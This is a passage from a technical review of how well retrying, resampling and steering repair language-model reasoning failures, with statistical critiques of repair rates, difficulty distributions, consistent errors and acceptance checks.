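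Under either rule, the researchers retried only traces already known to be wrong, so the experiment can't measure how often a retry turns a right answer wrong. A deployed version would flag right answers too. If a feature is roughly normally distributed, about 2.5% of right traces exceed the 1.96 threshold. R1 had 753 right answers on CRUXEval at L1, so a single feature would flag about 19 of them, nearly as many as the 20 wrong answers that R1 retried. Five independent features would together flag about 90.

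Building the trees also takes many more model calls than a blind resample, which needs only one, to the model that answers the question. The printed prompts have a language model label and attach one segment at a time, so one 65-segment trace in the paper would need about 130 calls.

For each flagged failure, the model received the original task again, with added guidance to reason concisely, simulate the function in a few steps, and avoid redundant backtracking. The guidance didn't include the failed answer or mention that an attempt had failed.

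### What the retries recovered

Fang and colleagues retried failures on CRUXEval and SAFIM but not on CodeLingua, where too few traces met the flagging rule. The 95% intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Model and collection | Level | First-attempt accuracy | Repaired / retried | Repair rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, CRUXEval | L1 | 94.1% | 16/20 | 80% | 58–92% |
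| | L2 | 79.1% | 11/51 | 22% | 12–35% |
| | L3 | 79.3% | 10/66 | 15% | 8–26% |
| QwQ, CRUXEval | L1 | 82.6% | 42/65 | 65% | 52–75% |
| | L2 | 74.5% | 4/30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| | L3 | 72.4% | 28/104 | 27% | 19–36% |
| R1, SAFIM | L1 | 69.5% | 47/119 | 39% | 31–48% |
| | L2 | 17.4% | 22/106 | 21% | 14–29% |
| | L3 | 16.2% | 13/78 | 17% | 10–26% |
| QwQ, SAFIM | L1 | 48.9% | 39/241 | 16% | 12–21% |
| | L2 | 12.9% | 25/397 | 6% | 4–9% |
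| | L3 | 9.4% | 13/332 | 4% | 2–7% |

The repair rate fell from L1 to L2 in all four series, by more than chance would explain. From L2 to L3, it fell slightly in three series and rose in one, but none of these changes is statistically significant. The data therefore show a drop when a second program is added, but not a steady decline with depth.

The repair rate rose in one series, QwQ on CRUXEval, from 13% to 27%. This could be chance ($p \approx 0.12$), but the choice of which failures to retry may also have contributed. CRUXEval has 800 functions, and the published accuracies fit 800 tasks at each level. If there were 800, QwQ retried about 47% of its wrong answers at L1 and L3 but only 15% at L2. The 30 failures retried at L2 may have been unusually difficult.

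The same assumption makes it possible to convert the CRUXEval repairs into percentage points of accuracy on the whole collection.

| Model | Level | Wrong first answers | Retried | Repaired | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | L1 | 47 | 20 | 16 | 2.0 points |
| | L2 | 167 | 51 | 11 | 1.4 points |
| | L3 | 166 | 66 | 10 | 1.25 points |
| QwQ | L1 | 139 | 65 | 42 | 5.25 points |
| | L2 | 204 | 30 | 4 | 0.5 points |
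| | L3 | 221 | 104 | 28 | 3.5 points |

These gains hold only if the program looked for flags among all 800 tasks. It must have looked beyond the fifth of L1 traces held out from training, because that fifth would contain only about 9 of R1's errors, and R1 retried 20. The gains also don't account for any right answers that retries made wrong.

The paper's introduction describes an improvement in accuracy of up to 80%, but that figure is a repair rate, 16 of 20 failures. Those repairs raise accuracy across the collection by two percentage points. On the longer chains, R1's gain falls much less steeply than its repair rate, from 2.0 points to 1.25, because it made over three times as many errors and so had more failures to retry. However, the number of retries per repair rose from 1.25 at L1 to 6.6 at L3.

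### Were the deeper failures breakdowns?

Some fall in the repair rate is expected even if the failures on longer chains are no deeper. Suppose a chain fails because of one program. The retry must fix that program and also get the others right again. If $R_1$ is the repair rate at L1 and $a_1$ is the first-attempt accuracy at L1, the expected repair rate for a chain of $d$ programs is about

$$R_d \approx R_1\,a_1^{\,d-1}.$$

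| Model and collection | L2 expected | L2 observed | L3 expected | L3 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, CRUXEval | 75% | 22% | 71% | 15% |
| QwQ, CRUXEval | 53% | 13% | 44% | 27% |
| R1, SAFIM | 27% | 21% | 19% | 17% |
| QwQ, SAFIM | 8% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

On SAFIM, this calculation accounts for most of the fall. The match may be partly luck, since by the same reasoning R1 should have got 48% of L2 tasks right on its first attempt, but it got 17%. On CRUXEval the observed repair rates are far below the expected ones, so something else must have made those failures harder to repair.

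One possible cause of the drop is the kind of data the functions handle. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave chains of functions to a model trained to simulate Python line by line. On functions that transform text, accuracy fell from 75% at depth two to 25% at depth five, even though the model got each function right at least 90% of the time when it was tested alone. On seven other kinds of function, including arithmetic, lists and dictionaries, the model got all 70 chains of depth five right. Rahmani attributes the difference to how the model splits text into tokens. If Fang and colleagues' longer chains contained more text operations than their single functions, repair rates could have fallen for this reason.

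The SAFIM prompts changed in other ways at L2. At L1 the model fills one gap and returns plain code, but at L2 and L3 it fills a gap in each of two or three programs and returns all the answers in one JSON object. The programs run in sequence, but each has its own problem description. One printed L3 task combines separate problems about permutations, deleting text and binary arrays.

Answering several problems at once can lower accuracy by itself. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put two to five unrelated programming problems in the same prompt. R1's average accuracy per problem fell from 63.4% to 40.8%, and QwQ's from 62.4% to 32.2%. If R1's accuracy fell by a similar proportion on SAFIM, it would get both blocks right about 20% of the time, close to the 17% it scored at L2. Pan and colleagues also avoided JSON because earlier studies had found that strict formats reduce performance.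 Adding a third program to the SAFIM tasks lowered R1's accuracy by only about one point, which fits a one-time drop from the new prompt better than a growing difficulty in tracking values.

Fang and colleagues also saw models get stuck on the longer SAFIM tasks, repeating a sentence until they ran out of tokens. Such loops can be an accident of sampling. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models looped more on harder competition problems, but the loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. But in one of the paper's examples, the model kept restarting its analysis and making the same mistake. A new attempt might avoid the repeated sentence and still make the same mistake, so a test of retrying needs to distinguish these two failures.

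The retry prompt may suit single functions better. Its guidance refers to simulating one function, "f", in a few steps, which fits a chain of three poorly. The printed example places this guidance before a SAFIM task, which has no function to simulate. Shorter reasoning may also make little difference on the hardest questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), training small Qwen3 models to reason more briefly changed accuracy mainly on questions they already solved 25% to 75% of the time.

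The guidance may have had little effect at any level. *SEER* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, asking QwQ for concise reasoning shortened its traces by only 5.4% and left its accuracy unchanged. Much of the recovery could therefore have come from sampling again. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 answers to each of a set of competition mathematics problems. QwQ's answer with the longest reasoning was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a random answer. For a later version of R1, the figures were 58.9% and 78.2%. An unusually long trace is partly an unlucky draw, so resampling should recover some answers even without guidance.

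Without a blind resample for comparison, we can't tell how much the guidance helped at L1 or whether it did harm at L3. The recovery rate from plain retries also varies greatly between kinds of task, even with the same model. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash retried web tasks with no memory of earlier attempts. It recovered 76 of 157 failures (48%) on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks, but only 6 of 61 (10%) on WebShop, a simulated shop.

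A single retry also can't show whether a failure is permanent. Suppose a model retries 100 failed tasks and repairs 20. It might have a 20% chance of repairing each task on any retry, so five retries would repair about 67. Or it might always solve 20 of the tasks and never solve the other 80, so five retries would still repair only 20. Both cases give the same result after one retry, but only the 80 failures in the second are breakdowns that retrying can't fix.

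### A more decisive test

A repeat of the experiment would need several versions of the retry, or arms, applied to the same failures.

| Arm | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Blind resample | Recovery from another attempt alone |
| The original guidance | Any further benefit from asking for concise reasoning |
| Unrelated text of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
| The guidance on first attempts | Whether a better first prompt makes the retry unnecessary |
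| Correct intermediate values supplied | Whether the model fails at carrying values between programs |
| One program per prompt | The cost of combining several problems and formats |
| Retries of flagged right answers | The damage rate |
| Retries of unflagged wrong answers | Whether flagged failures are easier to repair than others |

The first three arms follow the logic of Verma's placebo experiment. The advice Aphale and Singh borrowed from other failures would be a stricter control because it came from attempts with similar progress and had the same length limit. The arms should also have equal budgets, as *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) recommends for tests of self-correction.

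Rahmani's work shows why an arm that supplies intermediate values would be useful. On a task that repeatedly reassigns five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed on sequences of more than 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so the model only had to work out the resulting values, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. The model could update the values but tended to invent the next command. If supplying the first function's output repaired most failed CRUXEval chains, the problem would lie in computing that output or carrying it forward; if it repaired few, the problem would lie in the later functions. A fair test would also use only functions that the model reliably gets right on their own.

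*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) partly shows how to measure the damage retries do to right answers. The researchers told models whether each first answer to a four-option mathematics question was right or wrong, then let them answer again. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, but they had been told those answers were right, so this doesn't measure the damage from false flags. R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among the remaining options. A repeat of the coding experiment should also compare repairs with guessing, because some CRUXEval chains have only two possible outputs.

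Sorting failures by cause before retrying would test the breakdown explanation more directly. *RoboARCade* (2026) does this for models that control robots. In its better set-up, the model Fable completed a subtask on the next try 37% of the time after a slightly imprecise movement, 26% after a wrong approach, and never after choosing the wrong object. The order can differ between models, since Opus recovered slightly more often after a wrong approach (15%) than after an imprecise movement (12%). For coding chains, useful categories would include running out of tokens, a formatting error, a wrong value in one function, and a correct value lost between functions. If deeper chains had more hard-to-repair failures, the overall repair rate would fall even if each kind of failure were as repairable as before.

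Each failed task should get at least ten independent attempts per arm, to separate tasks with a low chance of success from those the model almost never solves. The sample also needs to be larger than the 51 failures R1 retried on CRUXEval at L2, and the chaining method can generate many more. Distinguishing a repair rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 failures per arm with the usual 80% power, although comparing arms on the same failures can reduce that number.

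A difficult function can appear in several chains, so their failures are not independent, and the intervals in the results table are probably too narrow. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had a similar problem with real Python bugs, where 181 failures came from 52 tasks, so it computed its intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual failures. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures, and adding a memory of the first attempt raised the estimate by 5.5 to 9.9 points. When the analysis resampled whole software projects, the intervals for these gains ranged from −2.9 to +24.8 points. For chained programs, the equivalent is to resample groups of chains that share a function.

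## Why some failures survive another attempt

When a retry fails, both failures may be due to chance, or the model may be unable to solve the problem in any reasonable number of attempts. Which is more likely depends on the model's success rate on that problem. If the model nearly always solves it, a failure is a chance slip, and one retry will usually fix it. If the success rate is low but not negligible, several retries have a fair chance of working. A failure is persistent when the model almost never solves the problem, however many times it samples in the same way.

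| Kind of failure | Example success rate | Repaired by one retry | Repaired within ten retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance slip | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Low but real success rate | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Persistent failure | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Whether a problem the model rarely solves counts as a persistent failure depends on the number of retries allowed. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten retries have about a 1% chance of producing at least one right answer, while 1,000 retries have about a 63% chance.

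One wrong output is rarely enough to tell these cases apart. Even ten leave some doubt, because a model with a 26% success rate on a problem will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

### A failure is evidence of a hard problem

A retry loop works on the problems that the model has just failed, and these include more than their share of hard ones. The Beta distribution gives a simple way to calculate the effect. It describes how the success rate $p$ varies across problems, with density

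$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ puts many problems near a success rate of 0, and a small $\beta$ puts many near 1.

A problem with success rate $p$ remains unsolved after $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. Multiplying the density by this factor gives the distribution among the unsolved problems, which is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+k-1}$. This is another Beta distribution, with $\beta+k$ in place of $\beta$, so the next attempt succeeds with probability

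$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+k}.$$

The table takes 1,000 problems with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$ and compares them with 1,000 problems that all have a success rate of 0.60.

| Attempt | Chance of success, varied difficulty | Solved so far | Chance of success, equal difficulty | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 600 | 0.60 | 600 |
| Second | 0.30 | 720 | 0.60 | 840 |
| Third | 0.20 | 776 | 0.60 | 936 |
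| Fourth | 0.15 | 810 | 0.60 | 974 |

Both sets have the same first-attempt accuracy, but the first retry fixes half as large a share of failures in the set where difficulty varies. In that set, the first attempt already solved the easier problems, so the ones left to retry are harder on average.

The size of the drop depends on $\alpha+\beta$. The first retry's success rate is the average rate times $(\alpha+\beta)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, which is half the average when $\alpha+\beta=1$ and about 99% of it when $\alpha+\beta=100$. Comparing the repair rate of a blind resample with first-attempt accuracy therefore shows how much the problems vary in difficulty.

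Hegde's results for LLaMA-2-7B-chat show a drop of about this size. The model solved 28.8% of 1,500 training questions on its first attempt, and 15.1% of the remaining questions when it retried them without a diagnosis. A Beta distribution with $\alpha+\beta$ of about 1.1 would produce both figures and imply a success rate of only about 10% for a second retry.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Beta distribution to predict how coverage grows with the number of attempts. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, but across a whole collection, the share of unsolved problems often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this slower decline happens when the density of success rates follows a power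 law near zero.

If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution across problems, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.6$, making ten times as many attempts leaves about a quarter as many problems unsolved. Without the hardest problems, the unsolved share falls faster. For example, repeated attempts to break the safeguards of Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the budget, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no power law in that case.

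These hard problems can use up an entire budget of attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has 120 attempts for eight programming problems. If it keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, a very hard third problem can take all the remaining attempts, and the system never reaches the other five. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even if the average success rate is 60%.

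Meir and colleagues prove that a system trying to solve as many problems as possible should try every unsolved problem once before retrying any of them. The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that the system doesn't know in advance which problems are hard. A system with many flagged answers can apply this by retrying each one once before retrying any a second time.

### The missing coverage on MATH

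Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved only 61% of Iyengar's 128 MATH problems within ten attempts because the problems varied in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, its average success rate of 27% would predict 96%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Without those 44, it could solve at most 84 of 128, or 66%, so it had nearly reached that limit after ten attempts.

A Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.324$ and $\beta=0.876$ has the same 27% average and gives 61% coverage after ten attempts, 81% after 100, and 96% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000 for this model on MATH, so two parameters chosen to match the first ten attempts forecast the next several thousand well. Under this distribution, the first retry of a failed problem succeeds 15% of the time, but an attempt after ten failures succeeds only 3% of the time.

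The 98.4% also means that the model eventually produced a right final answer to nearly all of the 44 problems. These problems are persistent failures for a system limited to ten attempts, but not necessarily for one that can make 10,000. The score depends only on the final answer, so some of those rare successes may be lucky guesses or the result of faulty working.

Much of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same 128 problems, and on 38 of them both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 software agents tested, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of the agents. Some of those 26 may have faulty tests or unclear descriptions, which would also cause a retry to fail.

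### Small risks in long tasks

A problem can have a low success rate even if none of its steps is hard. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability $q^n$. With $q=0.99$, this is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Each error in the 300-step task is random, but a blind resample has to get all 300 steps right, so it repairs only 5% of the failures.

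A long task can fail because small risks of error add up over many steps, or because later steps are harder, for instance if the model loses track of values as they accumulate. An experiment can separate these explanations by measuring the first-error rate at each step, which is the share of attempts that go wrong there among those with no earlier mistakes. If small risks merely add up, steps of the same kind have the same first-error rate at position 200 as at position 10. If the rate rises with position, length itself makes each step harder.

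*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured first-error rates in models that write out a search and mark each state they reach as new or as a duplicate. When the correct mark was "new", the first-error rate was 0.2972% per opportunity. At that rate, a model would get through 100 such steps without an error 74% of the time, and 500 steps 23% of the time.

The risk also varied by type of step. Marking states as new or duplicate accounted for 57% of the opportunities for error but 92% of first errors. In most first errors, the model confused the two marks. A longer search that needs more of these decisions would therefore fail more often, even if the model made no new kind of mistake. If duplicates became harder to recognise as the list of earlier states grew, the first-error rate would rise with position.

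The repair rate provides a second test of whether equal small risks are the only cause of failure. If they were, every task of the same length would have the same success rate, and a blind resample would succeed as often as the first attempt. In Fang and colleagues' depth experiment, DeepSeek-R1 got 79% of three-program chains right at first but repaired only 15% of the failures it retried. Even allowing for how the researchers selected those failures, some chains were probably much harder than others.

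The two causes can combine, because one hard step limits the success rate of the whole chain. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds 2% of the time, the full solution succeeds less than 2% of the time.

### Starting again from just before the error

When a long solution fails because of one random error, most of the work before the error is sound. Continuing from just before the error should succeed more often than starting over, because the model doesn't risk making new errors in the earlier steps.

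Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested how often a failed attempt can still reach the right answer from its last valid step. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro marked each segment of the reasoning as valid or invalid, with human checks. Zhu and colleagues sampled several new continuations from just before the first invalid segment. In more than 20% of failed attempts, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

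Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failures where a continuation succeeded came from the path the model took rather than from missing knowledge. No continuation succeeded for the other traces, which made up close to 80%. The researchers didn't compare the continuations with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of the recovered problems may have had a moderate success rate from the start, and an ordinary retry could have solved them too.

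Zhu and colleagues found that more than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the trace, and that 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. But the errors appear early partly because their position was measured relative to the length of the whole trace, and failed traces tend to continue long after the mistake. An error in the tenth segment is halfway through a trace of 20 segments, but only a fifth of the way through a trace of 50.

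Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, measured recovery without first locating the error. They cut failed Qwen3-4B solutions to AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they show, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply at a later cut and stayed low after it. The model may have settled on a wrong approach around that point.

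It may also reflect a shortage of tokens, since the saved text counted towards the original limit and a later cut left fewer tokens for the continuation. Jeon and colleagues report that another of their models often ran out of tokens before it finished. When they doubled the limit, the lead that their partway-restart method held over the best alternative shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. This suggests that the tight limit had caused many of the original failures.

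A retry can fail because it keeps too much of the original solution. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which a model was given the first 75% of a wrong solution to an AIME 2025 problem and rewrote the rest. The new ending continued a similar line of reasoning instead of repairing it, probably because the mistake was already in that first part.

Some failed answers have no correct early steps to resume from. In Hegde's experiment, 47.5% of LLaMA-2-7B-chat's failures came from a misread question or a wrong plan, with the arithmetic carried out correctly. If the model misread the question, the last valid point may be the question itself, and continuing from there is a blind resample of the whole answer.

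### Wrong answers that repeat

A model may also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. For each question, they produced one answer with greedy decoding and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these errors made up a growing share of the total. The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion.

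Checks based on disagreement cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently across samples. On science questions, a score based on the variety of meanings among Llama-3.1-8B's samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones. A classifier that uses the model's internal activations did better, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. A system that retries only when samples disagree will therefore not retry many persistent failures. Its repair rate may look good partly because the check never flags the hardest cases.

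A model that gives the same wrong answer sixteen times might still be able to answer correctly. If it had an 18% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in twenty. The low temperature also makes repetition more likely, so some of these errors might disappear at a higher temperature.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without a reasoning phase. Both modes use the same weights, so each model's training and size stay the same. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

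The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a question has $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, this chance is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, then $C=(4\times3+2\times1)/(6\times5)=0.47$.

$C$ was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Some increase would be expected if reasoning solved the easier problems and left only those with an especially tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode. $C$ was still higher with reasoning in all nine sets that had enough problems, with a median increase of 0.124.

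Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models answered correctly less than half the time, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. However, the remaining failures were more uniform.

A retry can be just as useful when a model's wrong answers match as when they differ. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model gives it two times out of ten and answers 12 the other eight. All of its wrong answers match, so $C=1$, yet each retry still has a 20% chance of success. The repair rate depends on how often the model gives the right answer, while $C$ measures only how the wrong ones are distributed. A high $C$ is a bigger problem for majority voting and for checks that look for disagreement than it is for retries.

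Some repeated errors also survive a change of prompt. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed model answers that 53 people collected for a graduate course. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the majority answer was wrong.

Ding calls a case confidently wrong when at least 80% of the samples agree and no more than 30% are right. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one. Only two or three people tried each question on average, so the 28% figure would probably be lower with more participants per question. Even so, many of the errors persisted across ordinary differences in wording.

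Changing the order of the options had more effect. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer under every order on only 56% of a subset of 48 questions. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 39% when the options were shuffled, though the sample is too small to be sure of that drop. An answer that depends on position can persist through any number of blind resamples and then change when the options are reordered, though the new answer may still be wrong. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, and retrying can't fix those.

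GPT-4.1 is well behind the models in use at the end of 2026, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement across its samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% were wrong. Ding took only ten samples per question and couldn't control the temperature.

Different models sometimes make the same mistake. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also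 included questions that Llama answered correctly. Ding's questions also had just three wrong options each, whereas Tan and colleagues allowed answers in any wording.

### Sorting failures by what repairs them

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried to separate failures that need another sample from those that need a different kind of intervention. Their main models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they had trained further for reasoning. Each model attempted problems from CRUXEval, GSM8K and GPQA ten times at a temperature of 0.6. They then tested five ways of making another attempt:

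- a blind resample;
- a higher temperature at one suspicious point in the reasoning;
- steering at one suspicious point;
- steering at one random point;
- steering at every token.

Steering here means combining the trained model with its ancestor, the version from before the extra training. Before it turns scores into probabilities, a model gives each possible token a number called a logit. If $z_S$ and $z_A$ are the logits from the trained model and the ancestor, steering uses

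$$z=0.7z_S+0.3z_A.$$

A blind resample alone was enough for 43% of 1,423 problems. For another 37%, resampling failed at least half the time and a different intervention had a success rate at least five percentage points higher. None of the five interventions worked for the remaining 20%.

These groups don't correspond directly to chance slips, low success rates and persistent failures. A problem entered the pool if the model had failed it at least once in ten attempts, so the model had already solved some of them nine times out of ten. Of the 1,625 problems with at least one failure, the model had failed 718 all ten times. The main protocol then gave each intervention three attempts, which is too few to establish that the model can't solve a problem in the last group.

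The 37% may also include many problems on which none of the four alternatives was better than the blind resample, but at least one looked better by luck. If all five interventions had the same 10% chance of success on each of three attempts at a problem, at least one alternative would still beat the blind resample by enough to meet the definition about 55% of the time.

#### The ranking argument

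Islah and colleagues argue that resampling cannot repair an error in which the model ranks a wrong token above the right one. If two tokens have logits $z_i$ and $z_j$, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}.$$

When $z_i$ is larger, this ratio is above 1 at every positive temperature. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never reverses their order.

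Steering can reverse it. Suppose the trained model gives the wrong token a logit 1 higher than the right one, while the ancestor gives the right token a logit 3 higher than the wrong one. After mixing, the wrong token's lead is $0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so the right token comes first. In general, if $\Delta_S$ is the trained model's preference for the wrong token and $\Delta_A$ is the ancestor's preference for the right one, the order changes when the weight on the trained model is below

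$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\Delta_A+\Delta_S}.$$

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that resampling will fail, because a sampler can choose the second-ranked token. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1 at temperature 1, and choosing the right one leads to a correct answer, then each new sample from that point has at least a 10% chance of being correct.

| Temperature | Probability of the right token | Chosen at least once in ten retries |
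|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 87% |

Although the wrong token ranks first in every row, retrying is certain to fail only under greedy decoding. Islah and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when the temperature is above zero, a token's rank affects only the probability that it is chosen, and their results confirm this. In the main group of failures that they attribute to a wrongly ranked token, blind resampling still solved 39.6% of problems within three attempts, compared with 65.1% of the problems that showed no dominant pattern. The grouping is therefore informative, but it doesn't identify failures that resampling can't repair.

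Failures are more likely to survive another attempt in two situations. First, some samplers discard unlikely tokens. For example, a sampler may keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If the wrong token alone has 96%, that sampler will always choose it. Second, the model may face the same likely mistake several times. If the right token has a probability of 0.1 at each of three separate points, the chance of getting all three right is 0.001, so the failure will persist under most retry budgets.

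#### Choosing an intervention from the failed attempts

The next step was to choose an intervention without trying them all. Islah and colleagues computed three features from each problem's failed attempts:

- how widely the trained model's token choices departed from the ancestor's preferences;
- how concentrated those departures were at one point;
- how much a change in temperature could affect the probabilities at that point.

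A fixed rule then selected an intervention based on which feature was unusually high. It applied steering at every token when departures were widespread, steering at one point when a departure was concentrated, and a higher temperature when the third feature was high. It never used a blind resample.

The table gives the average success rate per attempt. The middle column covers the 37% of problems on which another intervention had beaten the blind resample.

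| Method | All failed problems | Another intervention did better | Cost relative to a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resample | 37.2% | 16.3% | 1 |
| Fixed rule using three features | 37.3% | 28.5% | 1.4 |
| Classifier trained on the results of all interventions | 37.4% | 30.2% | 66.5 |
| Best intervention for each model and task, after trying all | 39.0% | 32.1% | 66.5 |

The rule gained 12.2 points on the selected problems (95% interval 10.0 to 14.4), lost 7.2 points on the rest, and tied with retrying overall. A developer can't get the gain without the loss, because identifying the selected problems requires trying the interventions first.

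Islah and colleagues also selected the group in a way that favours the rule, because they chose problems on which retrying had done badly and something else had done better. Any method that avoids retrying will tend to look good on those problems and bad on the others, even if all the interventions are equally effective. Selection alone would therefore produce a gain inside the group, a loss outside it and a tie overall.

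Other results suggest that the interventions do differ, but that neither is consistently better. On 49 CRUXEval problems that the 4B model had failed, steering at a suspicious point rescued 57.1% and retrying rescued 28.6%. For the 0.6B model on 195 CRUXEval problems, steering rescued 42.1% and retrying rescued 65.1%. A developer would have to measure both on their own model and task.

The ranking argument doesn't explain most of steering's successes either. At most of the points selected for steering, the trained model and its ancestor already agreed on the most likely token, so the ancestor had no ranking to correct. For the Qwen3 models, steering at a random point did slightly better than steering at a suspicious one. Steering may therefore help mainly by moving the model onto a different path, which a blind resample can also do.

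The method requires logits from both the trained model and its ancestor, and users of hosted models seldom have access to those logits. Islah and colleagues found similar patterns in two other small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-Math-1.5B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but tested no model with 7 billion parameters or more.

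## Repeated retries and wrong answers that pass the check

A retry loop can continue until an answer passes the acceptance check. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, each extra attempt is another chance for the loop to stop at a wrong answer.

### The acceptance ceiling

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a particular problem is right. The check accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, the false-acceptance rate. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$. The check accepts an attempt of either kind with probability

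$$s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

The loop returns a right answer on attempt $j$ if the check rejects the first $j-1$ attempts and attempt $j$ is both right and accepted. For independent attempts, this has probability $(1-s)^{j-1}a$. Adding these up over $N$ attempts gives the chance of returning a right answer:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-s)^{j-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the check accepts anything within $N$ attempts, and $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is right. More attempts bring the part in brackets closer to 1 but leave $a/s$ unchanged, so the chance of success can't exceed $a/s$. Iyengar proves a more general version for several models that share a budget.

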